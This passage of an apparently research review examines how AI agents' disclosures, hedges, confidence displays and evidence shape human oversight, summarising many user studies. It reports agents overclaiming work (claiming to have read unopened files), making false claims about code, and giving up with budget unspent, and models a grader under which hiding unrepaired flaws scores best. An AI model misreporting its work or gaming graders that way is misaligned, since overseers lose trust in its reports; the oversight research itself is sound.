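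Some of the models could send more strategic messages. When the prompt stated how many ranges to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct one in 84% to 99% of its messages. But using ranges would have lowered its payoff in this experiment, because the "reader" was a statistical procedure that had learned from earlier messages what each message meant. The result does not show how models would behave when vague messages would raise their payoff. The researchers also did not vary whether the reader knew about the bias, so they could not test whether models exaggerate more after a conflict of interest is disclosed.

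### Caveats in place of repairs

An agent might also disclose a problem instead of fixing it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study in which this happened. The researchers gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked for papers good enough for a leading conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, computing power for experiments, and several AI reviewers. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results and rejected both.

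The AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections. In the paper on tabular data, for example, the agent tried six statistics that failed to detect the change, then argued that no such method would work. Its AI reviewer pointed out that six failures could not establish this. The agent could have tried different methods or looked for better data. Over fifteen rounds of review, the agents' built-in reviewer never recommended accepting either paper. The agents responded to the most serious criticisms by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until they could describe the papers as honest.

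Both agents could have done more. Each finished with over half of its budget for model use unspent, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. The caveats also made the papers harder to use. A human reviewer called the paper on personas "dense and heavily hedged" and found it hard to tell what the agent had done.

The agents were not using caveats to hide misconduct. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented experiments or data in the final papers, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence failed to support them. The researchers blame poor judgement and a lack of creative problem-solving. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and gave the agents no option to report failure. The evidence comes from only five runs, although one used a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and showed many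 of the same weaknesses. The study also had no comparison group of agents that could not add caveats, so it cannot show that caveats reduced the effort agents put into repairs.

Training could encourage a model to add caveats instead of making repairs, even if nothing like moral licensing occurs in the model. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a sound report, catches half of all hidden flaws, and deducts 0.5 points for each one it catches. It deducts less for a flaw the model discloses. Trying to repair the flaw lowers the score by 0.05 points, perhaps through a penalty for long runs, and works 30% of the time. The table shows the model's average score for each option.

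| Deduction for an admitted flaw | Admit it | Try a repair, admit the flaw if it fails | Hide it | Try a repair, hide the flaw if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

With a deduction of 0.1, the model scores best by admitting the flaw and leaving it in place. With 0.2, it does best to attempt a repair and admit the flaw if the repair fails. With 0.4, a repair is still worth trying, but hiding a failure scores better than admitting it. Between admitting the flaw at once and trying to repair it first, the repair is better only if

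$$s\times d>k$$

where $s$ is the chance that the repair works, $d$ is the deduction for an admitted flaw and $k$ is the cost of trying. With these numbers, $d$ must exceed about 0.17. It must also stay below 0.25, the average deduction for a hidden flaw, or the model will do better by hiding what it could not fix.

A grader that catches more hidden flaws widens this range. Confession training also avoids the conflict, by scoring the admission separately from the answer. Kirgis and colleagues did not examine how their agents were trained, so the example shows only that ordinary rewards could produce this behaviour.

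### How to test agents directly

None of the studies discussed here compares how the same agent behaves after disclosing and after not disclosing. Comparing runs in which agents chose to disclose with runs in which they did not would be misleading, because the runs may differ in other ways, such as task difficulty, as they did in OverclaimBench.

A better experiment would assign disclosures at random. Researchers could give a coding agent a review in two parts and save its complete state after the first part, at a point where it had left some files unread. They would then continue from identical copies in three groups:

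- In the disclosure group, the agent tells the overseer which files it skipped.
- In the neutral group, it writes a progress note of the same length that does not mention the gap.
- In the warned group, it writes the neutral note, and the researchers tell it that the overseer already knows about the gap.

Every copy would then review the same new files, which would contain planted defects, with enough time to read them all. The researchers would compare how many files the agents opened, how many defects they found and how often they overclaimed in their final reports. If both the disclosure group and the warned group did worse, that would suggest that agents relax once the overseer has been warned. If only the disclosure group did worse, writing the disclosure would be the likelier cause. If the disclosure group did better, that would be the kind of consistency La Cava and Tagarelli found.

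A test for strategic exaggeration needs an agent with a stake in the overseer's decision, such as one instructed to get its change accepted. The agent would disclose that stake and then state its confidence in the change. Researchers would tell some agents that the overseer could discount the figure, and others that a fixed rule would use it as stated. If agents inflated their confidence only when the overseer could discount it, they would be exaggerating strategically. If disclosure raised the figure equally in both groups, an expected discount could not be the reason.

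The experiment would need about 360 independent runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misleading reports from 30% to 40%, and more if runs on the same task tend to have similar results. Three groups would require about 1,080 runs in total, slightly fewer than in OverclaimBench.

This design would measure the effect of one disclosure on the rest of a session. Repeated rewards for disclosure might also change a model's habits during training. To detect that, researchers would need to train two models identically except for the confession reward and compare their ordinary work.

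## How hedges change what people accept

An agent's hedges can change what its overseer accepts, even if disclosing leaves the agent's own behaviour unchanged. They can make her less willing to accept any of its work, or less willing mainly where the work is wrong. Suppose a developer receives 100 changes, of which 70 work and 30 are faulty, and accepts 90% of each group, or 63 good changes and 27 faulty ones. If hedges make her warier of everything, she may accept only 60% of each group. She then accepts 9 fewer faulty changes but also 21 fewer good ones, the same result she would get by rejecting at random a third of the changes she used to accept. If hedges appear mainly on faulty changes, she might still accept the same 63 good ones but only 9 faulty ones.

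Rejecting more changes, good and faulty alike, helps here only if accepting a faulty change does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as losing a good one, and the developer could reject more without reading any hedges. Hedges themselves improve her decisions only if they are well targeted.

### What a description adds and what a hedge adds

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used a puzzle to separate these effects. A person called the Helper sees a pattern of four pieces, while an AI Worker sees 24 similar-looking pieces but not the pattern. The Helper describes a piece and where it goes. The Worker then places one and reports back, and the Helper depends on that report because she cannot see the board. In recorded games, the Worker often just repeated the Helper's description, which sounded right whichever piece it had chosen.

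The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these games, with each person seeing one of five versions of the same placements. About 36% of the placements were correct. For each placement, participants estimated how likely it was to be correct and rated how confident the Worker sounded. They then chose whether to proceed, undo the move, ask the Worker to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction.

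| What participants saw | Correct placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | How confident the Worker sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| Message, description, and hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| Message, description, and hedges where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
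| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

Participants who saw the original message accepted wrong placements as readily as correct ones. Precise descriptions and well-placed hedges together cut acceptance of wrong placements from 78% to 36%, and each contributed about half of the drop.

The description let participants compare the chosen piece with the one the Helper had asked for. It lowered acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points and left acceptance of correct ones almost unchanged, although the Worker sounded just as confident as before. A coding agent could help in the same way by stating that it applied a discount before tax, so that a developer who wanted it applied after tax would notice.

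Adding well-placed hedges lowered acceptance of wrong placements by another 21 points. Acceptance of correct placements fell by only 5 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence for the hedges is weaker than for the description, because their effect on wrong placements barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). With both the description and the hedges, participants judged placements about as well as those who could see the board.

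The researchers added the well-targeted hedges knowing which placements were wrong, so the result shows what ideal targeting could achieve. Participants also judged recordings, and their choices had no effect on the game.

### When the model decides where to hedge

A deployed agent must decide when to hedge without an answer key. To imitate this, Poelitz and colleagues separately asked the model how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the right one, and added a hedge when the model spread its probabilities widely. Of the 42 placements that received a hedge, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements, so participants could learn very little from whether a placement had a hedge.

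They reacted to the hedges anyway. Compared with participants who saw only the description, they accepted fewer wrong placements (50% instead of 57%) but also far fewer correct ones (60% instead of 79%). For every 100 placements, they accepted about four fewer wrong ones and seven fewer correct ones. With the well-placed hedges, participants accepted about 13 fewer wrong ones and two fewer correct ones. The placements that participants did not accept were not necessarily lost, because participants may have asked the Worker to verify them.

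In the study, participants were reliably worse at telling correct placements from wrong ones with the model's hedges than with well-placed hedges. The study does not show that the model's hedges were worse than no hedges, because none of the differences in acceptance between the group that saw them and the group that saw only descriptions was statistically significant. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges "can do more harm than good", which the results suggest but do not establish.

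Further tests help explain why the hedges were so poorly targeted. The model's uncertainty rose when the Helper's instruction was vague, but it hardly rose when the researchers filled the board with look-alike pieces, even though errors increased from 19% to 50%. The model often switched to one of the look-alikes with little loss of confidence, instead of dividing its belief among the similar pieces. Hedges based on this signal would often alert a Helper to a vague instruction, but seldom to the Worker's confusion of two similar pieces.

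### When no hedge reads as approval

Hedging some outputs may also change how people read the others. Some of the model's wrong placements carried no hedge. Participants who saw the model's hedges accepted 62% of these, compared with 56% for participants who saw only descriptions. One explanation is that if an agent sometimes hedges, people assume it has good reason to be sure when it doesn't hedge.

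The increase was not statistically significant. With well-placed hedges, acceptance of the wrong placements they missed fell instead, from 51% to 37%, perhaps because the hedges made participants warier of the Worker in general. Unhedged errors may therefore gain acceptance, but the puzzle study does not demonstrate that they do.

As with reports that mention no gaps, the absence of a hedge can be some evidence that an output is right. Hedges can also fall on right outputs, however, which weakens this evidence. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $r$ the share of wrong outputs that carry a hedge and $f$ the share of right outputs that carry one. Then

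$$\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{no hedge})=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

If $r$ equals $f$, this is just $p$, and the absence of a hedge doesn't change the chance of an error. Poelitz and colleagues calculated how a rule that hedges the more uncertain half of placements would perform on a larger set of turns. For GPT-4.1, the rule would hedge 57% of wrong placements and 46% of correct ones. The absence of a hedge would lower the chance of an error only from 47% to 41% for GPT-4.1, and from 33% to 21% for the newer GPT-5.5, so an overseer would be mistaken to treat unhedged placements from either model as safe.

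Research on fact-checking has tested this effect with far more people. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) point out that a headline without a warning is ambiguous, because fact-checkers may have approved it or never looked at it. In their mathematical model, a rational reader should trust such headlines somewhat more once other headlines carry warnings. This makes true headlines more believable, but also any false ones that fact-checkers have missed.

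In the first of two experiments, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The label slightly lowered the perceived accuracy of the headlines that carried it, but it also raised the perceived accuracy of the unlabeled headlines by about a third as much. Among the participants asked what the lack of a label meant, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the headline.

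The second experiment used a more obvious label, the word "FALSE" stamped across the picture. Its 1,568 participants said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels, another saw the stamp on three quarters of the false headlines, and a third saw those stamps plus "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines. Participants who saw no labels would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. Those who saw only "FALSE" stamps would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines, but 36.2% of the false headlines without a stamp.

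The warnings still reduced willingness to share false headlines overall, from about 30% to 21%, because they covered three quarters of them. If both effects stayed the same size, warnings that covered less than about a third of false headlines would increase sharing overall. But the rise for unlabelled headlines should shrink as warnings become rarer, because a missing warning is then weaker evidence that a headline is true.

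Adding the "TRUE" stamps eliminated the implied truth effect and slightly reversed it, since readers could now see that a headline without a stamp was unchecked. An agent could similarly list what it has verified as well as what it doubts, so the overseer would know anything unlisted was unchecked. This works only if the list is accurate. The fact-checkers' labels were correct, but many agents in OverclaimBench claimed to have read files they had never opened.

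### How people interpret an AI's wording

The effect of a hedge depends partly on what people would have believed without it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, with the models' usual explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, which means much of the available information was not reaching the reader. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

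Longer explanations made participants more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An agent may therefore weaken the effect of a hedge by surrounding it with a detailed justification.

Steyvers and colleagues had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants were more confident in the answers when the wording was more confident. To estimate the effect of well-matched hedges, the researchers selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, participants' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

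Yet participants, who also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, were no more accurate in the selected cases. Most had no specialist knowledge of the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. Poelitz and colleagues describe a similar result from Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in which people relied more on an AI's high-confidence recommendations but decided no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Even a well-targeted hedge improves the outcome only if the overseer has a better option than accepting the output, such as running a test or asking an expert.

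In an earlier experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared confident answers with answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The hedges made people less confident in the answers and less likely to accept them. Poelitz and colleagues write that accuracy did not improve, but other papers describe the accuracy result differently. The study is therefore stronger evidence that hedges lower acceptance than that they do so regardless of whether an answer is correct.

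The choice of words can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that opened in different ways:

| Opening of the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be noise. Even so, people distinguish between hedges more sharply than models do. Liu and Cohan found that a model's internal confidence was similar for hedges such as "possibly" and "likely". A model's choice between two hedges may therefore strongly affect an overseer while giving her little information.

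Phrases can also have different effects in different languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) compared how the same people reacted to an AI's wording in two languages. Bilingual participants, 45 for each language pair, saw hard geography questions in English and in French, German or Japanese. They read only the opening of the AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

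Participants relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in everyday Japanese, so readers may take them as politeness or habit rather than doubt. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese too, but Japanese readers discounted the hedges, so the extra hedging did not protect them from overreliance.

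Rathi and colleagues estimated the resulting risk by multiplying how often people relied on strongly worded answers by how often such answers were wrong. The estimates were 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese for GPT-4o, and 25% and 55% for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. It also combines reliance on geography questions with error rates from a different test, so the comparison between languages is more informative than the exact figures.

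Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely more on plain answers, such as "The answer is", than on answers that express certainty. This fits the idea that people read the absence of a hedge as approval. People can therefore trust an agent too much even when it does not sound boastful.

### Telling people that the confidence is wrong

Stating confidence as a number avoids the ambiguity of words, but people may not notice when the number is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants guessed the city, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final choice. They were right about 65% of the time without help. In every group, the AI was right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending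 on the group.

In the first experiment, 126 people practised on ten photographs without learning the correct answers, then judged 30 more. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that its confidence was miscalibrated. Most thought it was about right, and they trusted the AI as much as the group with the calibrated AI did.

People switched to the AI's wrong answers more often when its confidence figures were too high, and ignored its correct answers more often when the figures were too low. The calibrated AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one.

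In the second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers stated at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback after each practice photograph and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. About three quarters of participants with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their decisions were no better.

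| | No explanation or feedback | Explanation and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Overconfident AI** | | |
| Switched to a wrong answer from the AI | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| Did not switch to a correct answer from the AI | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI's advice | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |
| **Underconfident AI** | | |
| Switched to a wrong answer from the AI | 29.6% | 32.1% |
| Did not switch to a correct answer from the AI | 83.3% | 80.3% |
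| Gain in accuracy from the AI's advice | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |

With the overconfident AI, the explanation and feedback led participants to follow fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, as a poorly targeted hedge would. The small difference in accuracy gain could be due to chance. Participants trusted both the AI's answers and its confidence figures less, even though the answers were as accurate as before.

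With the underconfident AI, none of these measures changed significantly. People should have relied on it more once they knew its confidence was too low, but their trust in its answers fell too. Li and colleagues suggest that people may take a lack of confidence as a sign of poor skill and overconfidence as arrogance.

The explanation may have failed partly because it gave participants the direction of the AI's error but not its size. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. The estimators in the house-price experiment had the same problem. A corrected confidence figure, such as Platt scaling produces, would have made it unnecessary for participants to adjust for the error themselves. The study did not test this, although the better results with the calibrated AI suggest that it could help.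 It also did not test the explanation separately from the feedback, so it cannot show which of them reduced trust.

### Asking a question instead of hedging

An agent that is unsure what the user wants can ask before it acts, and unlike a hedge, a question can bring in the information needed to avoid a mistake. But the models in Poelitz and colleagues' tests rarely asked. When shown the puzzle as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions to place a piece, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were at least somewhat targeted, as it asked on 22% of turns where the Worker in the recorded game had chosen the wrong piece and on 11% of turns where the Worker had chosen the right one.

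When an AI assistant asks questions, people can also become more willing to accept its errors. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated at the start. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within a week.

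| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions led to statistically significant increases in acceptance of both correct and faulty recommendations, by similar amounts. This is the opposite of a hedge that lowers acceptance of both. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty recommendations barely changed, from 22 points to 24, so participants were no better at telling them apart. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations.

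Part of the increase was a real benefit, since the recommendations suited participants' preferences better and fewer people asked for changes because of taste. But participants also felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check its work. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

Participants accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in a part of the decision that the questions had covered, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. They were also less likely to point out errors in the covered parts (23% compared with 37%). Someone who had told the assistant she wanted to install the lock herself might see that the recommendation matched this preference and overlook the late delivery.

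Zheng and colleagues could not separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of receiving a more personal recommendation, because the two occurred together. They also did not compare questions with hedges, so the study does not show which would leave an overseer with fewer errors. The questions in the experiment were all about preferences, while the errors involved separate requirements. Asking about the requirement itself, such as whether a two-week delivery would be acceptable, would have exposed the error.

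## Whether disclosures replace checking

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people spent less time reviewing recommendations after the assistant had asked them questions. A disclosure such as the note about the payment path can have the same effect if the developer assumes the agent has checked everything else. Whether the note helps her depends partly on how much she would have checked without it.

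### When to check only the flagged outputs

Suppose an overseer receives 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Checking an output uses 1 unit of resources and always finds any error, while accepting a wrong output loses 20 units. The agent hedges on 12 of the wrong outputs and 8 of the right ones.

| What the overseer checks | Cost of checks | Errors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 400 |
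| 20 outputs chosen at random | 20 | 16 on average | 340 |
| The 20 flagged outputs | 20 | 8 | 180 |
| Everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |

These hedges are fairly well targeted, since 60% of the flagged outputs are wrong, compared with 10% of the others. An overseer who used to check nothing saves 220 units by checking the flagged outputs, but one who used to check everything loses 80 units by no longer checking the rest. A check is worthwhile here whenever the chance of an error exceeds 5%, so she should have kept checking the unflagged outputs too.

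If the agent still flags 8 right outputs but catches $k$ of the 20 errors, checking only the flagged outputs costs

$$(k+8)+20(20-k)=408-19k$$

This is less than 100 only if $k$ is at least 17. The total is 104 with 16 errors flagged and 85 with 17.

Many overseers check some of the work. Checking $n$ outputs at random costs $400-3n$ on average, so an overseer who used to check 73 or fewer of the 100 would do better to check only the flagged ones. She would do better still by checking as many outputs as before, starting with the flagged ones. With time for 50 checks, she could cover the 20 flagged outputs and 30 others at an average cost of 150, compared with 250 for 50 random outputs.

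If each check caught an error only half the time, checking everything and checking only the flagged outputs would both cost 300 on average, because skipping a check does less harm when checks often miss errors.

### How displays of uncertainty change checking

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, recorded how much people checked an AI's answers when it displayed its uncertainty in different ways. They gave eight hard medical questions to 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four and wrong on four. Before choosing their own answer, participants could open the links in the AI's response or search the web in a panel on the same screen.

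One group of 48 saw no uncertainty information. The other three groups, also of 48, each saw a different display:

- The whole-answer display was a bar with a single percentage, which the model had stated when asked.
- The step-level display was a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it. Each had its own percentage, based on figures the model had stated.
- The word-level display shaded words in red, with darker shading where the model had given a word a lower probability.

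| Display | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Step level | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Word level | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Word-level shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so participants' accuracy did not improve. The researchers suggest that the shading reassured people about particular parts of an answer. Participants may have taken unshaded words as approved, as people can with unhedged outputs.

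The step-level display left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it opened links on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% in the group without uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues think people may have treated studying the diagram as verification. Reassurance alone does not explain the result well, because these participants were also less confident in their own answers (3.96 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.25).

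Some of the searches participants skipped may have been unnecessary. With the step-level display, participants searched on 15.7% of the questions the AI got right and 33.9% of those it got wrong. The rate for wrong answers is close to the overall rate in the group without uncertainty information, so the display may have helped people focus their searches on doubtful answers. However, they accepted about half of the wrong answers.

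None of the displays reliably changed accuracy. Outside checking may have helped these participants little, since one person who reported verifying carefully got only half the answers right, no better than guessing. A similar drop in checking could do more harm in programming, where running a test can settle whether the code works.

The experiment cannot show that the level of detail caused these differences, because each display used a different way of estimating uncertainty. The word-level display used token probabilities, while the other two used figures the model generated as text. The step-level display also gave arguments on both sides. The researchers say this design is realistic because each level of detail calls for its own method. They checked for obvious conflicts between the displays but did not correct the model's overconfidence, so better estimates might have led to different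 behaviour.

### Reviewing a computer-use agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people reviewing whole tasks in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web for its user. Twelve employees of a large technology company took part in each study.

In the first study, participants worked with the agent and reviewed its results. One participant had it add side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. Another noticed that the agent was not using an aquarium's official website but trusted the result anyway.

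The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised wrong results 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because the plan it shows can look sensible even when a step was carried out badly. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences.

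For the third study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant screenshots and log entries. Each participant judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half the results in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to find an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
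| Confidence when an error was missed (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display. They made two more correct judgements with the new display because they never rejected a right result when using it.

The display marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. The researchers added these marks by hand from the agent's record, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as complete got a green tick. They suspect the ticks contributed to the false confidence. Participants also tended to check what was easy to confirm, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

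Samples this small can reveal how people go wrong. The researchers watched participants accept a false log entry and heard them defend wrong results by pointing to a sensible process. But the samples are too small to show that the new display leaves accuracy unchanged. If the judgements were independent, catching 13 of 24 errors would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 35% to 72%. Researchers would need about 375 judgements of wrong results for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of ten percentage points.

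The differences in speed and confidence are also tentative. The confidence interval for the gain in speed includes zero. The comparison of confidence is based on 11 missed errors per display, and its interval almost reaches zero.

### Disclosures that point to evidence

A disclosure can make checking easier by naming the file, test or source that would settle the question. In the example with 100 outputs, halving the effort per check would reduce the effort of checking everything from 100 units to 50. It would also make a check worthwhile at a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%.

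Even a false statement can help overseers if it is specific enough to test. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, describe an agent that added a feature to cattrs, a library that converts raw data into Python objects. Developers can register their own conversion functions, and the agent wrote in its working notes that the new feature would still use them. A second AI agent reviewing the work tested this claim by registering a function that always returned 999. The new feature returned 1, so it was ignoring the developer's function. The result looked like a normal conversion, and a reviewer who had not read the note might never have thought to run this test.

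Luo and colleagues then measured whether such records help AI reviewers in general. They compared each of 339 code changes by agents with a reference solution and listed 882 problems. AI reviewers found 23.0% of these problems when they had only the change and the codebase, and 25.9% when they also had the full record of the agent's work. They found 29.0% with only the agent's messages, and 30.4% with a map of the record linked to the evidence. The presentation of the information thus mattered more than the amount, although the extra material could take more time and computing power to review. GPT-5.6 Sol both listed the problems and reviewed the changes, so these figures may not apply to human reviewers.

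People look at evidence when it is close at hand. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to accept an AI's verdicts on factual claims or ask for more research. Each claim came with two source documents, one click away in the same window. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to evidence on other websites, only 10–28% of people clicked.

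Written explanations partly replaced reading the documents. Among participants who saw only the AI's verdict and its percentage certainty, 83% opened every document. The share fell by about the same amount when the AI also explained its verdict (to 57%) or its uncertainty (to 55%). Participants who read less did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts, perhaps because both kinds of explanation quoted or summarised the documents, which made some flaws visible. Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotation could be very persuasive, especially when the documents are long.

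In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind separated the effect of an AI's evidence from that of its opinion. They built an AI fact-checker and showed different parts of its output to people judging whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. On 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence, showing people only its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its verdict was right, and did not lower their accuracy when the verdict was wrong.

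Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, people did significantly worse than they would have without help. The display carried general warnings in several places that the information could be misleading, but these gave little protection against a wrong verdict.

As people practiced, their accuracy without assistance rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and the quoted evidence stopped helping them with the difficult ones. By then, showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An overseer may therefore need different disclosures as she learns the work.

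Other research also favours evidence over general explanation. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that referred to specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. The AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict switching. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) argues that an AI's justifications can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they include information from outside the model.

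A citation can also work by making an answer look credible. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations alone raised reliance on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. But Warren and colleagues point out that participants opened a source only 22–28% of the time, and that the researchers had chosen sources containing correct information. An agent could gain the same credibility by citing a source that does not support its claim.

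### Evidence that does not settle the question

Tests are the most obvious evidence that code works, but agents often write the tests as well as the code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that such tests are not independent evidence, because the code and the tests can contain the same misunderstanding. The developer must therefore check whether the tests reflect what she wanted. If she asked for a discount before tax and the agent applied it after tax, the agent's test may pass even though the total is wrong.

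*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a passing test result can speed up approval even when the tests don't cover the main risk. It recommends starting with the claims that would matter most if they were wrong and asking what could disprove each one. For a database change, this might mean trying both the change and its reversal on realistic data. The advice is an engineering judgement and does not come from an experiment comparing kinds of disclosure.

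Attaching evidence helps little if the reader does not examine it. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), researchers planted a visible defect in each of 24 evidence files, such as an outdated snapshot or a summary presented as raw output. Two AI verifiers accepted all 24 files, while a simple program written to look for these defects rejected them all. An overseer who can define a defect precisely should therefore leave that check to a program.

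### Using confidence to decide what people check

Showing people the AI's confidence along with its verdict could mislead them, but Jain and colleagues used that confidence to decide which sentences people should check. They estimated it by running the fact-checker 50 times. They kept the AI's rating when confidence was above 62%, and people rated the remaining 280 of the 1,918 sentences.

The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Sending the low-confidence sentences to people raised accuracy to 89.3%, and giving those people the quotations and search results raised it to 91.3%. The method worked because the confidence figures were fairly well calibrated and people did better than the AI where its confidence was low. Since a fixed rule chose the sentences, nobody had to decide whether to check a high-confidence rating.

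These figures imply that about 125 errors remained among the 1,638 unchecked sentences. Having people rate all of those sentences would not have helped, because the AI was more accurate than people when its confidence was high. The worked example led to the opposite advice about unflagged outputs because it assumed every check was correct.

Directing people's attention can also help when they have time to check only some of the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) on detecting agents' covert misbehaviour. Sending selected cases to people increased the detection rate by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The setting was artificial, so the gain may differ in ordinary code review.

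### Checking the unflagged work

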